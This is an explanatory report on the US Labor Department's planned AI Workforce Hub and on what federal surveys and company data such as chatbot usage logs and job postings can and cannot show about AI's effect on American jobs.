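# The US Labor Department's AI Workforce Hub: public and company data on what AI does to jobs

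## What is the AI Workforce Hub, and has it launched?

The AI Workforce Hub is a US Department of Labor project to gather and publish evidence on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects jobs, skills, productivity and hiring in the United States. President Donald Trump's administration ordered it in July 2025 in the AI Action Plan, a federal strategy, under the name AI Workforce Research Hub. The department leads the work, three federal statistical agencies are to help, and 41 companies and other organisations have promised to share data and insights. By early December 2026 the hub had a page on a government website, but searches had found no public launch or data release.

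The most detailed public account of the plans for the hub comes from Taylor Stockton, the Labor Department's chief innovation officer, who spoke to a reporter at a technology forum in Washington on 28 April 2026. According to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026), Stockton expected the hub to open in "the coming months" and to include private-sector data that companies had never shared before. Stockton argued that much of the public talk about AI and work is speculation about what the technology may do. The hub would instead offer evidence of how far AI adoption has gone, how it affects productivity, and which jobs and skills employers want more or less of. If all goes to plan, Stockton said, it will become "the central source of truth for how AI is impacting work."

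That is a large promise, because researchers with good data still disagree about how AI affects work. An agency can be the central source for a figure that it alone collects, such as the number of people claiming unemployment benefits. For AI's effect on work, the most a hub could probably do is put the evidence in one place and make the disagreements easier to follow.

The interview also left open what the public would get. FedScoop described a portal of government and private-sector data. Stockton said many of the companies had never shared data "publicly or at the federal government in this way". That doesn't settle whether the data will be public, because a company can give records to the department without any outside researcher seeing them. It is unknown whether the hub will offer downloadable data, summary tables or only written findings.

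Stockton gave no launch date. He said the department was coordinating directly with the White House and wanted the launch to be "as impactful as possible". He called labour unions a "really important stakeholder" and said the department would keep engaging them, though none of the 41 organisations on the list the government later put online is a union.

### The mandate

The White House released the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The same day, the US Department of Labor published a list of the tasks the plan gave it, which included the hub, AI skills training, retraining for people who lose jobs to AI, and pilot projects. A month later, *America's Talent Strategy*, a plan by the US Departments of Labor, Commerce and Education to reorganise federal job training, repeated the hub's mandate in nearly the same words.

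The hub is to lead "a sustained federal effort" to evaluate AI's impact on the labour market and "the experience of the American worker". The labour market is easier to assess because jobs, wages and vacancies can be counted. No official document has yet defined workers' experience, but it could include the pace of work, monitoring by software, or whether junior employees still get to learn the trade.

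Under the plan, the hub would "produce recurring analyses", carry out scenario planning, and generate "actionable insights to inform workforce and education policy". These quotations from the plan come from Michele Hujber, writing for SSTI, an organisation that follows science and innovation policy.

A recurring analysis examines the same questions with the same kind of data at regular intervals, so readers can compare each edition with the last. A single study might find that a tenth of firms in some industry use AI to answer customers, but it would have to be repeated to show whether that share is growing. The mandate sets no interval, but the choice matters because monthly figures might show a shift in hiring while it is under way, whereas annual figures would mostly describe it afterwards.

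The department's scenario planning is to cover "a range of potential AI impact levels". Planners describe several plausible futures, work out what each would mean for (say) unemployment claims or demand for retraining, and look for policies that would hold up in most of them. A scenario is not a forecast and need not come with a probability. To invent two examples, AI might shorten the paperwork in most office jobs without changing the number of jobs in a low-impact scenario, and remove a third of call-centre jobs in five years in a high-impact one. Which scenarios the department has in mind is unknown. Planning for a range of outcomes also means accepting that nobody yet knows which will occur, which does not fit well with Stockton's talk of a central source of truth, a more ambitious goal than the mandate sets.

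The "actionable insights" are meant for the people who run training and education. In American government usage, "workforce policy" means public spending on job training, career services and apprenticeships. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor* (2026) describes how the department already steers some of that money towards AI skills. The clause in the hub's mandate uses the verb "inform" and gives the hub no authority over how anyone spends money.

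The mandate also names three partners inside government:

- The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), an agency within the Labor Department, produces the official figures on employment, unemployment, wages and consumer prices.
- The Census Bureau, part of the Department of Commerce, counts the population every ten years and surveys households and businesses in between.
- The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), also part of Commerce, calculates gross domestic product and the accounts that show what each industry produces and pays out.

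In the Talent Strategy, the agencies' role is to study AI's impact with "data they already collect", such as the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI. Their analysis would help to track AI adoption, job creation, displacement and wage effects. Displacement is harder to measure than adoption, because a firm can report whether it uses AI, but counting displaced workers requires a judgment about whether AI caused them to lose their jobs.

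Company data appear in neither this passage nor the department's July 2025 list. The feature that officials now talk about most, private data that nobody outside the companies has seen, came later. The mandate is broad enough to allow such data, but the administration's founding documents contain no rules on what companies must supply, in what form, or who may check it.

The hub rests on a presidential strategy, so a later administration could easily drop it. But a Senate bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would require the department to set up a hub, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). The administration also wants Congress to agree to merge the three statistical agencies inside the Department of Commerce, which the departments proposed in the same Talent Strategy. If Congress agreed, BLS would leave the Labor Department, and the hub would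 depend on another department for all of its official statistics. It is unknown how the hub would work then.

### Exposure, adoption and leading indicators

Three terms that recur in discussions of AI and jobs are easy to confuse. Customer service representatives are a good example. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of payroll records, names customer service and software engineering as highly exposed professions.

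AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist, whether or not anyone there uses it. A researcher can list the tasks in a call-centre job, such as looking up an order, explaining a bill or calming an angry caller. The researcher then judges whether AI could do each task or speed it up, and combines the judgments into a score. If AI could handle six of ten equally weighted tasks, the exposure score would be 0.6, whether a company had automated most of its call centre or had never bought an AI product.

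AI adoption means actual use of AI, which differs completely between the two companies. Managers and workers at the same call centre can give different but correct answers when surveyed about adoption. Representatives may paste customers' complaints into a chatbot on their own phones even though the firm has no AI contract, or they may ignore an AI system that the firm pays for.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, make the same distinction between potential and use. They write that early researchers estimated which occupations AI could affect, using expert assessments and O*NET, a database of the tasks in each occupation. Newer data from the AI companies Anthropic and Microsoft and from Ramp, which handles business spending, allow researchers to measure where people are using AI. But Edlich and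 Slok call an occupation "high-exposure" if it scores at least 0.5 on an index built from logs of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That index measures use, whereas "exposure" meant potential in most of the earlier literature. A figure on "exposure", from the hub or elsewhere, may therefore measure either one.

A small team can produce exposure scores for every occupation in the country without contacting a single employer, and several teams already have. Adoption data require someone to observe AI use or ask about it. In April, Stockton promised evidence of adoption and its effects, which the hub could not provide with another table of exposure scores.

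A leading indicator is a measure that tends to change before employment does. Job advertisements are the usual example. A call centre that expects software to take over simple enquiries will often stop advertising before it dismisses anyone, and let its staff shrink as people leave. If the advertisements stopped in March and the payroll shrank over the rest of the year, someone watching the advertisements would get several months' notice.

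This is only a tendency, however. Firms also stop advertising when sales are weak, and sometimes they start again before employment has changed. A series is a leading indicator if its past rises and falls came before those of employment fairly reliably. Stockton told FedScoop that companies' data contain leading indicators of changes in the economy. That may well be true of some of the data, but he cited no such record, and newer kinds of data, such as logs of AI use, have only a few years of history to test.

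### From a January launch to an "R&D lab"

The first launch date appeared on 24 November 2025, in a US Department of Labor blog post titled *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce*. Keith Sonderling, then deputy secretary of labor and now acting secretary, wrote of plans to launch the hub in January along with "innovation pilots", small trials of new ways to train workers. He said the greatest challenge from AI would probably be the speed of change, not job loss, and that training programmes would have to adapt as employers' needs shifted. Together, the hub's steady flow of data and research and the pilots' trials of new programmes would make that possible. The hub he described was still recognisably the research body in the Action Plan.

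January 2026 passed, and in March Sonderling still described the launch as upcoming. Two projects separate from the hub did come out that winter. On 13 February the US Department of Labor (2026) released its AI Literacy Framework, a short guide to what workers should understand about AI and how to teach it. The same month it opened a data portal with 42 datasets, on subjects from unemployment insurance claims to childcare prices by county.

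By March the description had changed. GovCIO's *Labor Department's New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI* covered an event on AI and education where Sonderling called the hub "a central source for information like the literacy framework" and for the legal consequences of using AI in hiring. That describes a help site, where an employer might check whether a CV-screening tool breaks discrimination law. Sonderling also said the department was looking for public and private partners to share data, so research remained a purpose, but a secondary one. The article's summary was in the present tense, saying that the hub "provides AI literacy tools and hiring guidance", so someone who read only the summary could easily have concluded that the site was already open.

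The department's announcements in April did little to clarify what the hub is for. In a release of 2 April on a joint programme with the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds basic research, the department promised to connect the programme's local centres with job centres, apprenticeships, the literacy framework and the AI Workforce Hub. The release presents the hub as one more resource for people who run training. Stockton's interview of 28 April, by contrast, was all about data and evidence. On 29 April the department launched a different website, the AI in Registered Apprenticeship Innovation Portal, and called it a "one-stop resource" for building AI skills into apprenticeships. Anyone looking for news of a hub launch that spring is likely to find this portal and may mistake it for the hub.

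The US Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub*, an undated page on the White House's site ai.gov, gives the current official description of the hub. The page was online by 10 July 2026. According to it, the hub "will be an R&D lab" that combines public and private data sets to study changes in demand for jobs and skills, the adoption of AI and its effect on productivity, and workers' experience. The description no longer includes literacy guidance or hiring law. The page lists the 41 founding partners, including Microsoft, Walmart and the jobs site Indeed, and says they have committed to share data and insights with the department. It also quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, calling the hub the administration's "most ambitious effort" to understand how AI is reshaping the economy.

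The hub's stated purpose seems to have shifted only temporarily. The documents from 2025 describe research, the remarks from March 2026 mostly describe guidance, and everything since late April describes research again, now centred on company data. The public record does not show why the March description differed. Sonderling may have tailored it to an audience of educators, or the department may have planned all along to put research and guidance on one site, and may still do so.

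The difference affects what would count as a launch. A guidance site has launched once its pages are up, and most of the material Sonderling mentioned in March already existed or was easy to write. A research operation has done little until it publishes results, with enough about the data and methods for others to judge them. The department could post literacy materials and partners' logos on a website and truthfully announce that the hub had launched before it published the evidence Stockton promised.

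### Where it stands

The latest direct evidence is from Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*, dated 26 August 2026. Sonderling, by then acting secretary, said that the department had signed memorandums of understanding with "a lot of these tech companies". A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement that often records what each side intends to do without binding either to do it, and the terms of these ones are not public. Sonderling named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon as companies that share data with the department on how businesses use AI now and how the companies expect adoption to change. He said the department needs this data because "the government does not have the data", while large technology companies and other large employers do.

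The Axios article does not name the hub, but it is fairly safe to infer a connection because all four companies are on the July list of founding partners and the stated purpose is the same. Axios says the company data would supplement traditional government statistics and give BLS more information about how companies are adopting AI. If so, some of the data may go to BLS rather than a separate portal. It is unknown how the department will divide the work between BLS and the hub.

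Sonderling also said that the findings would be public. That is a narrower commitment than the data portal FedScoop described in April, because the department could publish its conclusions while keeping the underlying records private. There may be good reasons to do that, since payroll files and chat logs contain personal and commercial secrets, but outsiders could not then repeat the calculation.

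Public information about the hub is sparse after August. On 1 September, the top items on the US Department of Labor's workforce news list were from July and covered grants, shipbuilding jobs and skills data. None announced the hub's launch. Searches up to early December 2026 found neither a launch announcement nor a first data release. The department could have released data quietly or shared it with selected researchers, but the prominent public launch that Stockton had in mind in April has probably not happened.

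Two of the hub's founding partners, the Washington policy organisation Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and the chipmaker NVIDIA, ran a joint task force on AI and work. In its final report, SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, published in December 2026, the task force finds that "we lack sufficient real-time visibility" into AI's effects. It recommends that the government create a data partnership, led by the Labor Department and run by BLS, to combine data from industry, states and educational institutions. This is the task force's proposal, not the department's plan, but it closely resembles what the hub is supposed to be. SCSP and NVIDIA have promised to supply the hub, and they would have less reason to recommend such a partnership if the hub were already publishing. They may also think that BLS should run it because of its long experience with confidential records.

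The department missed its January 2026 date more than ten months ago, and no official seems to have publicly explained why. Stockton's remarks suggest that one reason was the time it took to recruit companies with useful data, which was a priority. If so, the memorandums that Sonderling described in August are the result of that recruiting. The hub's budget, staff, publication schedule and first release date are unknown.

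## What do federal statistics say about AI and work, and what do they miss?

Most of the federal data that the hub is meant to analyse are already public. One survey records which firms use AI, and others record what jobs people do and what they earn, but no federal source records all of this for the same firms and workers. Beech (2026) reviewed these sources in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation. Beech, who directed policy on workers and technology at the Labor Department under President Joe Biden, concluded that the sources cannot yet show conclusively whether or how AI is changing the labour market.

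### The main sources

The table gives the usual samples and schedules in round numbers.

| Source | What it observes | Sample or coverage | Delay before publication | Occupation? | AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey (Current Population Survey) | People in households | 60,000 households a month | About three weeks | Yes | No |
| Payroll survey (Current Employment Statistics) | Jobs on employers' payrolls | 120,000 businesses and government agencies a month | About three weeks | No | No |
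| Job openings survey (Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey) | Vacancies, hires and departures at workplaces | 16,000 workplaces a month | About five weeks | No | No |
| Quarterly count (Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages) | Jobs and total pay, from employers' unemployment insurance filings | More than 95% of US jobs | About five months | No | No |
| Occupational wage survey (Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics) | Jobs and pay in each occupation, reported by employers | 1.1 million workplaces over three years | Six months or more | Yes | No |
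| Employment Projections | Expected jobs in each occupation ten years ahead | Whole economy, modelled from other sources | New edition each year | Yes | No |
| Business survey on AI (Business Trends and Outlook Survey) | Firms | 1.2 million firms, with about 20,000 answers every two weeks | About two and a half weeks | No | Yes |

Only the last source covers AI use, and it does not record occupations. To study how AI affects customer service representatives, researchers have to take AI use from one source and the number of representatives from another, then assume that the two are related.

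The household survey is the only one that is both quick and broken down by occupation. It also records age, which matters because much of the concern about AI involves young workers. But its sample is small for this purpose. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter Leading Economists Call for More Data on AI and Jobs* (2025) points out that response rates have fallen significantly over the past decade and that the sample last grew in 2001.

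Employers answer the payroll survey from their own records, so Beech considers it more precise on pay than the household survey. But it doesn't cover who the workers are or what they do. If a bank replaced 500 clerks with 500 software engineers, its headcount would not change. The job openings survey can show whether an industry is shrinking because firms are hiring less or because more people are leaving, but it doesn't break this down by occupation either.

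The quarterly count covers nearly every payroll job, so it has almost no sampling error, but it arrives late and leaves out independent contractors. The occupational wage survey has the finest detail on occupations, but each edition pools three years of employers' answers. If a job began to disappear this spring, most of the answers in the next edition would predate the decline. The projections are forecasts, so a projected drop in the number of bookkeepers is not evidence that AI has replaced any. BLS also did not design the projections to capture the pace or timing of changes from AI.

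The business survey covers all employers except farms. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025), the sample consists of six panels of about 200,000 firms. Each firm gets the form every 12 weeks for a year and needs about nine minutes to fill it in. Answering is voluntary, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve Board note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, counted an average of about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025, or roughly one firm in ten. Reweighting can correct for a shortage of, say, small builders among the replies, but not for differences between the small builders who reply and those who don't. If firms that use AI were more likely to answer, the published rate of AI use would be too high.

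Some quicker records offer limited help. The Labor Department publishes unemployment insurance claims every week, but Beech cites a BLS finding that in some years most unemployed people did not apply for benefits. Larger employers must file WARN notices before mass layoffs, but these go to state and local governments, not the federal government.

### How many firms use AI?

In a Census Bureau survey, 25.0% of US employer businesses reported using AI between 19 October and 1 November 2026. The figure comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, in which the consultancy Kent Applied keeps a running table of the bureau's results. It was the latest rate found by early December, although the two-week schedule suggested another release on 3 December.

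In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison then found the new term in the survey's files. He reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) that since 19 October the form has asked whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The question covers use "in the last two weeks" and "in any of its business functions".

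Among AI developers, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. The owner of a small firm who uses a chatbot to write advertisements could reasonably doubt that the chatbot counts. At the same time, the Census Bureau replaced the question's technical examples, such as machine learning and natural language processing, with everyday uses, including marketing, customer service and pricing. The new name may lead more firms to answer no, and the clearer examples may lead more to answer yes, but the two effects can't be separated in the results.

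So far the combined effect looks small. The rate was 24.6% in the last round with the old wording, 24.2% in the first round with the new wording, and 25.0% in the round after that. With 20,000 answers, sampling error alone gives each figure a margin of at least 0.6 percentage points either way, so the 0.4-point dip may be due to chance.

The share of firms that don't know whether they use AI has risen more noticeably. Allen found a share of about 10–11% in late 2025, and IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports 13.9% after the change, though nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. These firms still count in the total, which lowers the published adoption rate. If 13.9% also applied to the latest round, about 29% of the firms that gave a definite answer used AI.

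An earlier rewording had a much larger effect. Until autumn 2025, the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms answered yes. In November 2025, the Census Bureau widened it to any business function, and 17.3% answered yes. A law firm that used AI only to sort its invoices would probably have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

The bureau had also missed three survey rounds that autumn during a pause in its operations, so it never asked both questions in the same period. Even so, the change in wording must account for nearly all of the jump. Allen calculates that adoption had grown by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025. At that pace, it would have grown by only about half a point in the eight weeks between the last old figure and the first new one. In manufacturing, where office uses of AI had presumably gone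 uncounted, the reported rate more than doubled.

Any chart that runs through November 2025 without a break therefore shows a surge that did not happen. The most reliable official measure of growth comes from the ten and a half months between the two rewordings, when the question stayed the same and the rate rose from 17.3% to 24.6%.

AI use varies widely by industry. In spring 2026, the rate was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes publishing and software, and 33.9% in finance and insurance, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In retail it was around 14%.

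### Counting firms or counting workers

Estimates for the end of 2025 differ even more, depending on whom the survey asked and what it counted.

| What the figure counts | Source of the data | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | Census Bureau business survey | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | Census Bureau business survey | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Real-Time Population Survey | 41% |
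| Firms that use AI, weighted by number of employees | Survey of Business Uncertainty | 78% |

The second figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, and the others come from Allen. The Real-Time Population Survey, an academic survey of individuals, gets 5,000 to 6,000 responses a round. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty covers executives, 1,032 of whom answered its AI questions.

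Weighting by employees raises the measured rate of AI use because large firms employ most workers and use AI more. In Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but have 27% of the workers, while firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and have 56% of the workers. In Willison's averages for the six survey rounds to early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees use AI, compared with between 21% and 24% in the size groups below 50. Applying those rates to Allen's distributions gives about 23% of firms using AI and about 34% of workers with an employer that does.

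When the Census Bureau weighted its answers by employment, its rate rose only from 18% to 32%. That closes 14 of the 60 percentage points between its survey and the business survey that found 78%, although Allen suggests that the different mix of firms in the two surveys accounts for a considerable share of the gap.

The rest probably has more to do with the questions and who answered them. The Atlanta survey gave executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles. The Census Bureau asked a yes-or-no question about the previous two weeks, and the person filling in the form may not know what every department does. Executives may also feel some pressure to report that they use AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found an adoption rate of 69%.

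Neither weighted figure measures the share of people who use AI, because if one department of a 10,000-person company uses it, employment weighting counts all 10,000. Allen advises choosing the measure that fits the question: the Census Bureau's rate for the share of businesses using AI, the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers using generative AI, and the executives' figure as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work. The hub could truthfully publish any of these as "AI adoption", so readers will need to know which one it is.

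### What firms report about jobs

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the second round, from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In the first round, two years earlier, the figures were 2.8%, 2.6% and 94.6%. The answers were similar for large and small firms, though information firms were somewhat more likely to report a change.

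This is the closest thing to an official answer on AI and jobs, and it suggests that AI had not yet caused widespread job cuts by early 2026. But the percentages count firms rather than jobs, so a company that cut 5,000 jobs counts the same as a bakery that added one. Firms that left positions unfilled may also not have considered this an effect of AI.

Yotzov and colleagues found similar results over a longer period. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment in the past three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

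Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed, a technology news site, describes a July 2026 working paper in which the Bureau of Economic Analysis compared expected use with actual use six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it six months later. The survey's question about future use might therefore serve as a leading indicator of adoption. But the bureau also found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

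### Why a small fall disappears in one month's data

Suppose that 600 people in one month's household survey are young workers in highly exposed occupations. If the survey had drawn different households that month, the number would have been a little higher or lower by chance. The standard error, which measures this chance variation, is roughly the square root of the count:

√600 ≈ 24.5 people, and 24.5 ÷ 600 ≈ 4.1%

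A 95% margin of error is about twice as wide, or 8% either way. This percentage stays the same when the sample is scaled up to the whole country, so if the 600 stood for 1.5 million workers, the true number could plausibly be between about 1.38 and 1.62 million.

If the group's true size shrinks by 5% before the next survey, the expected count falls from 600 to 570, a loss of 30 people. Both months contain chance error, so with two separate samples the standard error of the change is √(600 + 570), or about 34 people. Only a fall of more than about 67 people, or 11%, would stand out from chance error.

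The actual survey is somewhat more precise than this because interviewers return to about three-quarters of the same households the next month. Under the very generous assumption that those households add no chance error to the comparison, all the error comes from the quarter that changes, about 150 members of the group each month. The standard error of the change then drops to √(150 + 150), or about 17 people. The margin is still 34 people, or 5.7%, so a real 5% fall would be indistinguishable from no change.

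In practice the error would be larger, because the survey samples households in clusters and coders may put the same job into different occupations from one month to the next. With separate samples, it would take about 3,000 people in the group, five times as many, to detect a 5% fall. Analysts can average several months instead, but then they learn of the fall later, and they gain less precision than they would from interviewing new people because many of the people are the same each month. A continuing decline would eventually show, since at 5% a month the group would shrink by almost a fifth in four months.

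### Gaps that a bigger sample would not fill

A larger household survey would reduce the sampling error, but it would not show which workers have employers that use AI. The Census Bureau collects data on AI adoption in its business surveys. It also runs the Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics programme, which uses quarterly state wage records to follow workers from one employer to the next, with a delay of four to six months. Beech points out that the bureau has not linked the two datasets. Linking them would let researchers see whether pay and employment changed differently at firms that adopted AI.

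Most states' wage records do not include occupation, so they cannot show which jobs have changed. Employers file these records so that states can run unemployment insurance, and a state can calculate a benefit without knowing the worker's occupation. Most of the records also lack hours, so a fall in quarterly earnings could mean a lower wage or fewer hours. A growing number of states now collect job titles, hours and work locations. Brookings' *States are innovating on labor market data* argues that such records could also reveal more about job quality, and that federal standards would help.

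Workers' own accounts of AI are also missing. *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, a set of slides by former acting Census Bureau director Ron Jarmin, lists three surveys with AI content: the business survey, the more detailed Annual Business Survey and a survey of management practices. All three go to businesses, so they can miss employees' private use of chatbots. The Annual Business Survey has changed its AI questions from one edition to the next, and its 2023 edition asked about technology's effect on workers without separating AI from other kinds of automation.

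Even perfect records of occupation would miss changes within a job. If software starts to handle the simple calls at a call centre, the representatives may spend all day on angry customers and disputed bills. Their job title, headcount and pay can stay the same while the work gets harder. O*NET, the federal database of tasks, should capture this change, but Beech notes that its sponsors update each occupation infrequently, from an average of only 71 observations, and that some of the data go back to 2006. An exposure score built on O*NET in 2026 may therefore rely partly on descriptions of tasks that workers gave long before chatbots.

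### What changed in 2026, and what might

The most useful addition so far is the Census Bureau's second AI supplement, a set of extra questions whose results appeared on 7 May (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). It covers AI use in 15 business functions, from finance to customer service, as well as training, changes to workflows and firms' reasons for not using AI. The results show where in a firm AI is used, which the regular yes-or-no question cannot. But the bureau collected the responses over only three months, and they describe firms rather than individual workers.

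The switch to "super intelligence" could make federal surveys harder to compare. Giella reports that some federal agencies still write "AI". If two agencies ask about the same technology under different names, it will be hard to tell whether a gap between their figures is real or comes from the wording.

Outside groups want the household survey to cover AI too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* proposes three monthly questions on AI adoption. It also calls for AI questions in a new long-term survey of young Americans that begins collecting data in 2027, and warns that the agencies are already designing the questionnaire. Monthly questions would record AI use, occupation and employment in one federal source for the first time, although small samples would remain a problem. The foundation's *Understanding AI's Labor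 Market Impacts* suggests that the hub support an occasional AI supplement to the household survey and questions on AI spending in a Census Bureau business survey. None of these proposals is a department plan, though bills in Congress would require some new questions.

The Labor Department announced an open data portal on 18 February. The Department of Labor (2026) said the portal would replace an older page that held only enforcement data from five agencies, and would let programmers request data automatically. The announcement also mentions "artificial intelligence compatibility", which means that AI tools can find and use the data. None of the datasets the announcement names measures AI use at work. The department could conveniently publish the hub's results on the portal, but it is unknown whether it plans to.

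One proposal would reduce the data the federal government collects on workers. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, voted 2–1 for a proposal to end a reporting requirement that dates from 1966. Companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, must report each year how many men and women of each race work in each broad type of job. Most of the 22 speakers at a hearing on 11 August opposed the plan, which was still open for public comment at the time, according to *Researchers, advocates rail against government's efforts to end workforce data collection* (Savage and Olson, 2026).

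Supporters of the proposal argued that the reports are a burden and encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Two employer groups disputed this and said companies use the figures to find discrimination. One large company had found that its staff referral scheme kept producing the same narrow set of applicants.

The reports contain nothing about AI, and their job categories are too broad to single out an occupation such as customer service. But they cover whole companies every year. If AI reduced office support work at large employers, the reports could help show whether women or particular racial groups lost more of those jobs. The household survey would often include too few people to answer that question.

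## What can company data add, and whom does it leave out?

Companies have some records that federal statistics lack. An AI developer can see what people ask its models to do, and a payroll firm can tell within weeks that a client has stopped paying someone. But each company sees only its own customers or staff, who may be quite unlike the rest of the workforce.

Officials have said little about which records the hub will get. Sonderling told Axios that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon share data on businesses' AI use and expected adoption. The founding partners have promised "data and insights" in general terms, which could mean anything from payroll files to summary slides, and any more specific description would be a guess based on each company's business.

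### What the founding partners probably hold

The table sorts the partners on the US Department of Labor's July 2026 list by the data they are likely to have. It does not show what any of them has agreed to supply.

| Likely data | Founding partners | What the records could show | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI usage | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Tasks that people use AI for | Users' jobs, and people who use other products or none |
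| Other business technology | Cisco, NVIDIA, ServiceNow, Snowflake | Firms' use of computing and software | Most effects on staff |
| Job advertisements and profiles | Burning Glass Institute, Eightfold AI, Handshake, Indeed, Lightcast, LinkedIn | Vacancies, skills and job changes | Jobs that nobody advertises, and people without profiles |
| Payroll and personnel | Deel, Oracle, SAP, UKG, Workday | Pay, job titles, hiring and departures | Firms that use other software |
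| Business spending | Mastercard, Ramp | Payments for AI | Free tools, and purchases made elsewhere |
| Staffing | Bullhorn, ManpowerGroup, Randstad, Workwhile | Demand for temporary workers | Most permanent jobs |
| Large employers | Accenture, PepsiCo, Tennessee Valley Authority, Walmart | Changes within one workforce | Every other employer |
| Training and education | Cornerstone, Guild, JFF, Julius Education, Pearson, PowerSchool, Western Governors University | Courses and qualifications | Often, whether training led to a job |
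| Research and membership | Josh Bersin Company, New American Industrial Alliance, SCSP, SHRM | Surveys and analysis | Day-to-day records of most workers |

Some partners fit more than one row. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, for example, and Amazon sells AI services and also employs a huge warehouse workforce.

Anthropic and the payroll firm ADP were not on the list, and searches up to early December 2026 found no later version. ADP's absence is probably the greater loss, because it has more than 1.1 million clients worldwide. ADP describes itself in its *News Briefs* as a "Founding Partner" of RAISE US, but that is a separate retraining initiative. Anthropic already publishes data on how people use Claude, which the hub could use without an agreement.

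### AI usage logs

The Anthropic Economic Index, a published series, is an example of the data an AI developer could supply. Software matches each anonymised conversation with Claude to the most similar task in the federal O*NET database, then adds up the conversations by occupation. A developer's logs grow continuously, but the index had only five waves of data between December 2024 and February 2026.

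*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares the index with official employment figures. Computing and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but account for 32% of conversations on Claude's consumer service and 52% through its business channel. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of the workforce but account for 0.7% of conversations.

Yin and Ogut are only partly right to treat these gaps as evidence of who uses Claude, because the software classifies the task without information about the person's job. If a baker asks Claude to repair the bakery's website, the conversation counts towards web development.

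In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers instead. The survey records each worker's occupation and lists the ten most important activities for that occupation according to O*NET. The worker then picks the ones they regularly do and says which of those they use generative AI for.

AI use is much less concentrated in the survey than in the chat logs. Yin and Ogut report that the top 5% of tasks account for 19% of AI use in the survey and 57% in chat data. More than 15% of the OpenAI chats fall under editing written materials, a task found in occupations that employ only 1.6% of workers. The survey is also limited, because workers can't report using AI for a task outside the ten.

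Anthropic also turns usage into a score for each occupation. It counts a task if AI could in theory do it and people use Claude for it enough in work-related settings. Tasks that people fully automate get full weight, and tasks where Claude assists a person get half. The score is an average across tasks, weighted by how much time workers spend on each.

Suppose a customer service representative spends 30% of the day on tasks that Claude automates, 40% on tasks where it assists, and 30% on calls without AI. The score would be 0.3 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.5. The half weight for assisted tasks is a judgment, and a different weight would change the score even if the job stayed the same.

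Scores can also change because a product attracts new users. Between the first and last waves of Anthropic's data, 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. In that period, Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, and gained many business customers. Yin and Ogut consider changes like these a more natural explanation for the shift than better models. If the hub published such scores, a rise could mean that AI had spread to more of an occupation's work, or only that one company had won new customers.

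Chatbot logs are least useful for finding people whom AI has replaced, because a clerk who has lost a job to AI no longer sends work messages to a chatbot.

### Job advertisements and profiles

Indeed updates its index of job postings weekly for 55 sectors, and anyone can use it, according to *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025). The federal job openings survey is slower, and only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete it each month, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Indeed's data could show a turn in hiring sooner.

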